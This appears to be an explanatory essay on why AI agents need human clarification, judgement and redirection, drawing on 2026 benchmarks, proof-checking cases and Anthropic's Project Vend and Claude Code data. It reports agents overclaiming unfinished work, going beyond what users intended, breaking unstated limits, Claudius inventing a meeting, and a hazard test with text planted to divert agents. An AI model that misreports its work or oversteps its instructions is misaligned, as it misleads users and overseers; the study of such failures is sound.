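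If the model is 60% confident in one reading and acts on it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. If it asks first, it will choose the right reading, and the value is 10 − 1 = 9. With confidence p, the comparison is:

value of acting = 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

value of asking = 9

Acting is better only when p is above 14/15, or about 93%.

Greater skill at translation doesn't change the model's 60% confidence that the client wants the legal translation. It may even strengthen the case for asking. If a better model makes the right result worth 20 instead of 10, acting at 60% confidence yields 10 and asking yields 19, so the model should act without asking only if its confidence is above 96%. Knowing the client better weakens the case for asking. If the model knows that this client's last six leases all went to court, its confidence might rise to 95%. With the original values,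 acting then yields 9.25, slightly more than asking.

Whether to ask also depends on how much asking lowers the payoff. If the client is in meetings all day and a question lowers it by 6, asking yields 4, the same as acting at 60%. The example also assumes that the client can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, examines which questions users can answer and points out that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result.

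Sometimes the model can look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses agents that can search old records, ask a person, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the missing detail, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to about 17% after one failed search and 10% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the detail was never there. At some point, asking becomes the better choice. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, since it can carry on while the person answers.

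Wang and colleagues also consider several agents that rely on the same person for answers. In their example, one coding agent needs the time zone that defines a business day in a sales report, and another needs the rule on whether shoppers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person can answer only one question at a time. If the first agent could have found its answer in the records, its question delays the second agent unnecessarily.

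### Agents with part of the task missing

Several experiments from 2026 measure how much performance drops when a request leaves something out, and how much of the loss agents recover by asking questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that models could already do and deleted one or two details from each request. On 100 tasks involving various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every complete version, but on only 47% of the incomplete ones. That rose to 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions.

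For 15 of 233 shortened requests for office work, the deletion did no harm because the agents worked out the missing detail every time. Another 146 led to failure in every trial. Harmless gaps are probably more common in ordinary requests, since the researchers favoured deleting details that looked important and hard to guess.

Models also ask fewer questions when the user seems less available. Over 300 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It made less progress on the tasks when it asked less.

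An agent can ask only about the gaps it notices in its instructions, and many appear only after work has begun. Trinh and colleagues built 300 programming and database tasks with three to five such gaps in each, and an agent had to fill all of them to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% of those in the programming tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about 23% and 27%, respectively. With full information, Opus 4.6 passed 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks. When it had to ask for what was missing, it passed 39% and 9%. The models may have done worse at programming because they knew enough about common practice to make a plausible guess for almost any gap. Claude also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

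Models can learn to ask useful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. Newer commercial models have improved a great deal. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed scores of about 38 for Opus 4.6, about 77 for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 80 for Muse Wonder 1.0.

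The newer models still need the missing facts. The benchmark excludes any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching, so a model that passes has almost certainly asked. Someone who uses a model that asks good questions no longer has to foresee everything it will need to know, but still has to answer them.

Unstated limits are harder for agents to notice than unstated goals. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete ones. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task within the user's limits in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the goal, that fell to 12.5%. When they left out the limits, the agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs but broke at least one of the user's limits every time. In one scheduling task, for example, the incomplete version left out a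 ban on accessing secret material.

Agents that asked a question got no reply, so many of the failures without a goal came from agents that had sensibly stopped. A person who had never heard of a rule might well break it too, so the zero reflects the missing information and isn't a fair measure of the agents' conduct. Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done if they had received the full instructions whenever they asked a question. Success without the goal would have risen to 36.6%, but success without the limits only to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked about limits. An agent can't get far without knowing what to produce, but it can finish the job without any sign of trouble when it doesn't know about a ban.

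The same experiment shows how poorly skill with complete instructions predicts success with incomplete ones. Two versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna, had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete. Averaged over the incomplete versions, they came fourth and fifth. The scaffold mattered as well. Agents asked questions in about 27% of incomplete runs in one scaffold and in 9% to 11% in the other three. (How often agents stop to ask in real work is a separate question.)

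When agents don't ask what a user means, they often guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an out-of-date file, in wordings that ranged from exact to vague. A vague request might refer only to "the old one" when several things fitted that description. Across five combinations of model and scaffold, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than the user intended in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

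The agents were hardly less willing to act when given hints that a mistake would affect a shared system and be impossible to undo. By the reasoning in the lease example, they should have been more cautious. If the loss from a wrong reading is 95 instead of 5, the model should act without asking only when it is more than 99% confident.

### Could a system infer everything?

Someone could object that all this missing information exists somewhere, and that a system that had read the client's emails, calendar and past leases could infer that this lease is going to court. People who have worked together for twenty years need very few instructions, and a machine could read twenty years of correspondence in an afternoon. Once the system was more than 93% confident, asking the client would only waste their time.

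The objection is largely right about wishes that people have but haven't stated. The Minecraft assistant inferred parts of a plan it had never seen, and the agents in Pu and colleagues' tests filled some gaps correctly every time. Trinh and colleagues maintain that some context will always remain in people's heads and that no model can infer it from its surroundings. That may be true, but the amount depends on what people write down and let the model read. The need for explicit instructions should shrink as models learn more about the people they work for.

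The objection is weaker for choices the person hasn't made. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is fixed from the start and the person knows its value. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ differ between rounds, but the person is still the only one who knows it. Neither model describes someone who hasn't decided yet.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated shopping, music and other apps, includes an example of both situations. A user asks an agent to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds several recent shirt orders and has to ask which one the user means. The user already knows the answer, and a well-informed agent might have worked it out. Then the agent finds that the larger size is out of stock. The user could take a different size, ask for a refund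 or keep the shirt, but may not have thought about any of these options until now.

On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of tasks when it had to get the missing information from a simulated user, and 78.1% when it had that information from the start. The researchers could provide the information up front only because they had written the user's answers in advance, including what the user would choose if the first request was impossible. A real shopper would often have to decide when the question came up.

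People sometimes leave choices open on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts in which the parties could settle every term at the start but prefer to renegotiate once they know more. Software projects often leave choices open too. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes knowledge work as a continuous flow of choices about what to build, how to interpret the goal and which trade-offs are reasonable. The client who commissions the software can't state all of these at the start, because many arise from discoveries made during the work.

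A system may still predict what someone will choose. If a shopper has taken a refund nine times out of ten when a size was out of stock, a refund is a good guess, though with the values in the lease example, 90% confidence would be slightly too low to act on without asking. But the shopper's decision may depend on things they learn only now, such as the price of the alternatives, and until they decide, the prediction is neither right nor wrong. Similarly, the shop may never have decided whether customers can combine the coupon with the loyalty discount. In that case, its records contain no policy to find, and an agent that picks an answer has made the policy itself. Being able to guess what the owner would say doesn't establish that the agent is entitled to do that.

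Knowing what each person wants may also not be enough when a system works for several people. A landlord and a tenant who share one summary of a lease may want it to stress different clauses. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a machine that serves people whose interests can differ widely. They point out that people may misrepresent their preferences to get a better result, which makes those preferences harder to learn. In the game they analyse most closely, the researchers chose to have the machine maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. A system could know exactly what the landlord and the tenant each want and still not know whether to give them equal weight or favour the one paying for the summary.

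## Why does someone have to judge the results?

Clear instructions don't guarantee a good result. The software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct translation on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a model translates a particular lease correctly with probability *p* on each run, and that the runs are independent. Over *k* runs:

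P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(all correct) = p^k

If *p* is 70% and a client orders four translations, at least one is correct 99% of the time, but all four are correct only 24% of the time.

The first figure, which researchers call pass@k, describes what the model can do. But a client who reads no German can't tell which of the four translations are correct. Picking one at random gives a 70% chance of a correct translation, the same as ordering only one. The client benefits from the other three only if somebody or something can recognise a good translation. The second figure matters to a firm that sends out four translations a day without reading them, because at least one will be wrong on about three days in four.

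The judge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct translations and 20% of wrong ones, and the firm keeps running the model until the reviewer accepts something. The chance that the accepted translation is correct is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

If the lease is harder and the model translates it correctly in only 10% of runs, the share of translations accepted by the same reviewer that are correct falls to 33%. To bring that share back to 91%, the reviewer would have to accept only 1% of the bad translations. An unreliable model therefore needs a better reviewer than a reliable one does.

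### Tasks a model does only sometimes

An average score doesn't show how reliable a model is on each task. A model that scores 70% on a benchmark might have a 70% chance of solving each question on any attempt, or it might always solve the same 70% of questions and never solve the rest. If each model got four attempts per question and needed only one to be correct, the first would score about 99% and the second would still score 70%.

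*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines capability separately for each question. A question is beyond a model if the model's chance of success is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 failures in a row. A question is feasible if the chance is at least 12.5%, or an average of at least one success in eight attempts. Questions between the two limits are transitional.

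These limits are convenient but rough. A model that solves a task once in 400 attempts will fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, so some tasks that look impossible are only very unlikely to be solved. At the other limit, a model will fail all eight attempts at a barely feasible task about a third of the time. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, so they would hardly call this level of performance an ability.

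Errors compound over the steps of a long task. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time and any mistake ruins the answer, it succeeds in 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the model completes the whole task about 17% of the time, and the task counts as feasible. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, one of them based on Rubik's Cube, and then giving them chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models could do longer tasks that they had never practised, but they got worse at some individual problems because the training rewarded only the average score.

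Checking the result of each step makes the whole task more likely to succeed. Suppose a perfect checker inspects each of the five steps before the model moves on, and allows up to four attempts at each. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 96% of the time instead of 17%.

Extra attempts help much less when they all repeat the same mistake. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models errands in a simulated set of nine apps, then repeated the errands with four hazards added. The hazards were a change requested by someone other than the user, a record containing text meant to divert the agent, text suggesting a change in an app outside the task, and an action that returned an error without showing whether it had gone through. Average success fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Thirteen of the models made four attempts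 each, and for 12 of them the best of four attempts with the hazards was still worse than a single attempt without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 44% on the best of four attempts with the hazards and 93% on a single attempt without them.

The agents were also poor judges of their own work. Lia and Dipta flagged a run for overclaiming if the agent reported success on an unfinished task or described an action it hadn't taken. With all the hazards present, the share of flagged runs rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. Users who relied on the agent's closing message would often have thought an unfinished errand was done.

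### Automatic tests

The easiest way to judge software is with an automatic test, a program that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. These tests are fast and reusable, so AI developers use them to score models and to provide rewards during training.

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared tests with human review. It gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. One job was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made up of several characters. The projects' programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per job and had written tests for their solutions. The agent couldn't see these tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs.

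METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found that none was ready to merge, meaning that the project could adopt it without substantial extra work. Four had passed every test, but of these, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar rules, and one still had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original job had taken.

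The sample is small, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects, so the estimates are rough. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards. The model is nearly two years old and ran in a basic scaffold, and METR thought instructions written for each project might close some of the gap. A current model that has read a project's rules probably writes the documentation. But the tests could not detect missing documentation, because nobody had written a test for it, and the quality of documentation is hard to express as a test.

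Tests can also pass work that should fail. METR had to exclude several runs in which the agent found the human solution online, because copying it would have counted as success. Lia and Dipta mention an audit that found a benchmark was marking empty answers as correct.

Two studies from 2026 look at what happens to code after testing. One, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and others, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't obviously broken. But reversal is a lenient standard, because a working change that nobody needs can stay in a program for years.

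The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, compared coding activity with finished products. According to MIT Sloan's account, *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases or into experiments that people rightly abandoned. Still, writing code was evidently only one of the limits on how much software reached users. People also had to decide what was good enough to release and worth releasing, and they have more to decide when code is written faster.

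### Expert review

Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems a challenge called First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced a proof for every problem. Experts found that two of the ten held up, which a reader could not have determined from the confident tone.

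Expert judgement is slow and can be uncertain. OpenAI submitted its own attempts, made with a model still in training, and its chief scientist said experts thought at least six were probably correct. Other mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six.

Experts also make mistakes about what is already known. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in published papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of a solution. The mathematics was correct, so someone had to ask whether the results were new to find the error, which checking the proofs would not have revealed.

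Shared beliefs can mislead a whole field. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that people's belief in the conjecture probably limited their progress on it.

### Proof checkers

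In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it doesn't tire as a human reviewer does. This check is far stricter than a test, because a proof can cover every list a sorting program could be given, while a test might cover a thousand.

Somebody has to rewrite the proof in Lean's language first, which used to be slow work for people. Human authors skip steps that readers can fill in and rely on centuries of published results, but a Lean proof must include every step, even the trivial ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude did this for one of the most famous theorems in mathematics, a job expected to take people years. Claude finished in 11 days and proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains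 that the finished proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps.

A checker like this makes an unreliable model useful. If a model produces a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, Lean can discard the other 999 without anyone reading them. In the lease example's notation, *p* can be tiny because the checker almost never accepts an invalid proof.

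Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Someone has to translate both the claim and the proof into Lean, and Lean will accept a correct proof of a mistranslated claim. Anthropic's documentation for a November 2026 proof makes this point, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude proved that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a quantity that differs from the determinant of a matrix only in its plus and minus signs. Lean confirmed the statements in the formal files, but a reader has to confirm that they match the paper. Reading a statement is much less work than reading a 70-page proof, but the reader has to know what the statement should say.

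### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much of the judging a proof checker can take over. The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is on or switch 9 is off". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps, so each extra switch doubles the work.

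Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of *n*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this fraction has a floor, so that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that breaks through any such floor. Its running time, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) give it in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, is

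2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent divided by *n* is log log n / √(log n), up to a constant, and this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof on the same date, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and Anthropic also checked its proof in Lean. OpenAI's Lean check covered a slightly weaker time limit than the one in the company's paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Lean verified the proof of that limit, but seeing that the limit was strong enough, and that the paper claimed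 more, required comparing the formal statement with the hypothesis and the paper.

Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. That claim covers only the discovery, so a person may still have given the model the problem. The Lean files can't show who chose the problem or what either model was given to work with, because a proof is equally valid whatever prompted it. Even if a model chose the hypothesis itself, people had formulated it 27 years earlier and built hundreds of papers on it.

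In similar cases, people made the choice. For an earlier release in October, OpenAI gave a model 4,000 unsolved problems, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 agents that settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow in September.

The person who sets the problem doesn't need to be an expert. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and his later messages were mostly encouragement. About 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half, reviewing one another's arguments and testing them numerically, and found a new lower bound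 related to the hypothesis.

Outsiders can tell little about a model's reliability from a list of its successes unless the company also reveals which problems it tried. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged after an earlier set of ten results that the company had attempted other major problems without success. AGMAI, a mathematical advisory panel set up at OpenAI's prompting, has recommended that companies publish how they selected problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

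### Judgements that a valid proof leaves open

After Lean confirmed the proofs, people still wanted to know whether the new algorithms were useful. For practical purposes, they aren't. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated that neither Anthropic's algorithm nor any in a related family can outperform the best older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, a number with roughly 1,800 digits. An engineer with a real scheduling problem therefore has no reason to change software, even though the theorem is correct.

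Researchers also had to work out what the result meant for work built on the hypothesis. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers had assumed it, and a WIRED headline quoted a description of decades of research as "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion. They turned to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Roughly, it is the assumption that no algorithm can lower the exponent from *n* to a smaller power, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than that, so they don't contradict this hypothesis. For many problems, researchers can replace the stronger assumption with this one and lose only an arbitrarily small amount in the exponent of their results.

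People also need to understand the results. Another OpenAI proof began where a paper by the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen had stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that checking the calculations might take an afternoon but wouldn't explain why anyone would have tried that approach or what else it could prove. Impagliazzo made a similar complaint in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, saying that a mathematician's thought process is often more valuable than the solution.

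OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, to lead a group that would examine and explain its proof. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the group also had to credit the researchers whose ideas the model had used. Its members work unpaid, and SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* describes an open letter in which they ask how the field should reward people who check and explain AI results.

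### Could AI do the judging?

A capable model could attempt most of the tasks in the last few paragraphs. It can search the literature for an earlier solution, estimate when an algorithm becomes useful and explain a proof. Impagliazzo expects AI to do most of the solving while people verify and explain, but only "until next year, when AI progresses further".

There is already evidence that AI judges work. Lia and Dipta had two language models read complete runs and decide which of seven defined kinds of failure had occurred. The models agreed with a programmed grader on at least 95% of the individual verdicts. That is impressive, but high agreement is easier to reach if most verdicts are "no failure". A judge that never reported a failure would still agree with the grader 95% of the time on a kind of failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

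Models have also become better at recognising when they have failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* describes a Stanford professor who sent OpenAI the same unsolved problem each time it had a new reasoning model. For about a year the answers were wrong. In July 2025 the model still couldn't solve the problem, but it said so. The high rate of overclaiming in Lia and Dipta's much newer tests suggests that this progress doesn't yet extend to messy errands.

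A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If two judges each accept 20% of wrong translations and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 4%. If they are copies of one model and misunderstand *Besitzer* in the same way, both accept the same 20%, so the second judge catches no additional errors. Judges from different developers may help, and so may tools that work differently from a language model, such as a legal dictionary or Lean.

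Someone who wants to rely on an AI judge can test it on cases with known answers. Lia and Dipta did this with their programmed grader, which classified all 21 test cases correctly. As with the 128 failed attempts, a run without exceptions only limits how high the true rate of exceptions could be. If the cases were a random sample, 21 correct verdicts would still be compatible with an error rate of about 13%, and it would take around 300 correct verdicts with no errors to bring that below 1%. A firm could pay for 300 careful human verdicts once and then let the judge handle a million translations with occasional checks, so there would be very little human judging per result.

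However, someone has to supply the known answers and decide what the judge should count as success. Lia and Dipta decided what counted as overclaiming. METR's reviewers had a list of five faults that matter to people who maintain large projects. Lean depends on axioms and rules that mathematicians settled long ago, and on somebody's statement of the theorem. In ordinary chat, a model used as a judge takes its standard from the prompt and from post-training, which draws heavily on people's ratings of earlier answers.

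Even a better judge has to get its standard from the person who needs the work. An AI might check a short English summary of the German lease faster, and perhaps more reliably, than a solicitor. But whether the summary succeeds still depends on whether the client is going to court or only wants to know if dogs are allowed.

Standards can also change as machines do more of the work. METR suggests that tidy formatting and documentation might matter less once AI agents maintain the code, since agents type faster and remember more than people do. An AI judge could apply the looser standard as easily as the strict one, but whether a project should adopt the looser one depends on whether its owners expect anyone to need to read the code.

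An agent could set its own standard, as the agents on the simulated island did when they tried to beat their own records for tower height. A program could score those towers accurately without human help, but the scores would be useful only to someone who wanted tall towers.

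## How often do people redirect agents at work, and why?

A solicitor may find that the first of forty translated leases describes the tenant as the owner. Rather than wait for the other thirty-nine, the solicitor can stop the agent, explain the difference between *Eigentümer* (owner) and *Besitzer* (possessor), and let it continue. This corrects the agent's method without changing its task.

Suppose a buyer then makes an offer for the building and only wants to know when each tenancy ends. The agent may have made no mistakes since the correction, but a table of dates is now more useful than another thirty translations. Once the table is finished, someone has to choose what to do next. The agent could write to the tenants, check the dates against the rent records or go back to the translations, and the table doesn't show which of these the client wants.

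Better instructions at the start would prevent only some of these redirections. The solicitor could have explained *Besitzer* in advance, but could not have mentioned a buyer who had not yet appeared. People also change their minds after seeing the work. A client who reads three full translations may realise that a page of notes on each lease would be enough.

An agent can also lose directions it has already received. When the software shortens the history of a long job, someone has to repeat any details that were dropped. The Rundown AI mentions experimental features in OpenAI's Codex that let the agent keep notes when this happens and search the earlier text. These features should save people from repeating themselves, but they can't supply facts that arrive partway through the job or decisions the client hasn't made.

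### An agent runs a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Under its prompt, Claudius owned the business, was supposed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could decide most of its next steps by itself. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

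The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

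Poor memory may explain why the correction didn't last, since Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its prompt. It may also have given in because customers kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. Either way, somebody would have had to repeat the correction.

Sometimes correcting Claudius didn't work at all. One day it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after recording in its notes an invented meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

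Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, when Claudius ran on newer models (Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) with better tools and new instructions. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic made these changes over the same months, so the contribution of the newer models is unclear, but it considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. With a rule like this, people correct the agent once instead of every time a customer asks for a quote.

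Anthropic also tried having another agent direct Claudius. The new "CEO", Seymour Cash, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night. In one exchange they celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of achievements with talk of "eternal transcendence". Autonomy statistics based on running time can therefore overstate how much useful work agents do.

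People often had to step in. When an engineer proposed agreeing in advance on the price of a large January delivery of onions, both agents readily supported the deal until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague had to explain that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. Staff also made the largest decision about what to do next, which was to open shops in New York and London because employees there felt left out.

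The agents probably needed more rescuing than they would have in an ordinary shop, because many customers were trying to trick them for fun. Today's models would also avoid some of these mistakes. But even a more capable agent would not have known that the London office wanted a shop unless somebody had told it.

### Records from Claude Code

The best public source on how often people redirect agents in ordinary work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyses millions of interactions. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The unit of analysis is a turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

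Most turns are short, with a median of around 45 seconds that stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The longest turns grew much longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Possible reasons are that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work.

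Turn length is a poor measure of how well the work went. A faster model shortens turns, and so does splitting a job among several agents. Renaming one function takes seconds however much the user trusts the agent, while a stuck agent can produce a very long turn.

Figures from Anthropic's staff are more informative because they include a measure of success. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. These changes are consistent with better models needing less correction. But staff had also had four more months to learn how to write requests, and interventions per session would fall if they divided their work into smaller sessions. The intervention figure covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged which tasks were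 hard and which had succeeded.

As users outside the company gained experience, they automatically approved Claude Code's actions more often, but they also interrupted it more often. Claude Code normally asks permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times.

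The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens and has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic takes the higher rate of interruption as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. They may also be attempting harder work, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes instead that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

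Anthropic then had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
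| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People most often interrupted agents to correct their method. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. In another 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next part themselves, so an interruption doesn't always mean the agent had gone wrong. The listed reasons account for 68% of interruptions, and the other causes were too varied or too rare to list.

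People may change their minds more often than the 5% suggests. If a user does so after Claude finishes a turn, their next message counts as a new turn instead of an interruption. The same is true when a user chooses the next job. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so people have many chances to redirect the agent without interrupting it. The table leaves out those messages, so it mostly covers corrections and shows almost nothing about how people decide what comes next.

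Many of Claude's own stops were requests for direction, such as asking which approach the user preferred or what a vague request meant. Asking for a password is not a request for direction, because the agent may know exactly what to do and lack only the access. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. That suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, although Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Its researchers could not check because privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions.

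Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them, which may explain why the harder work had less supervision.

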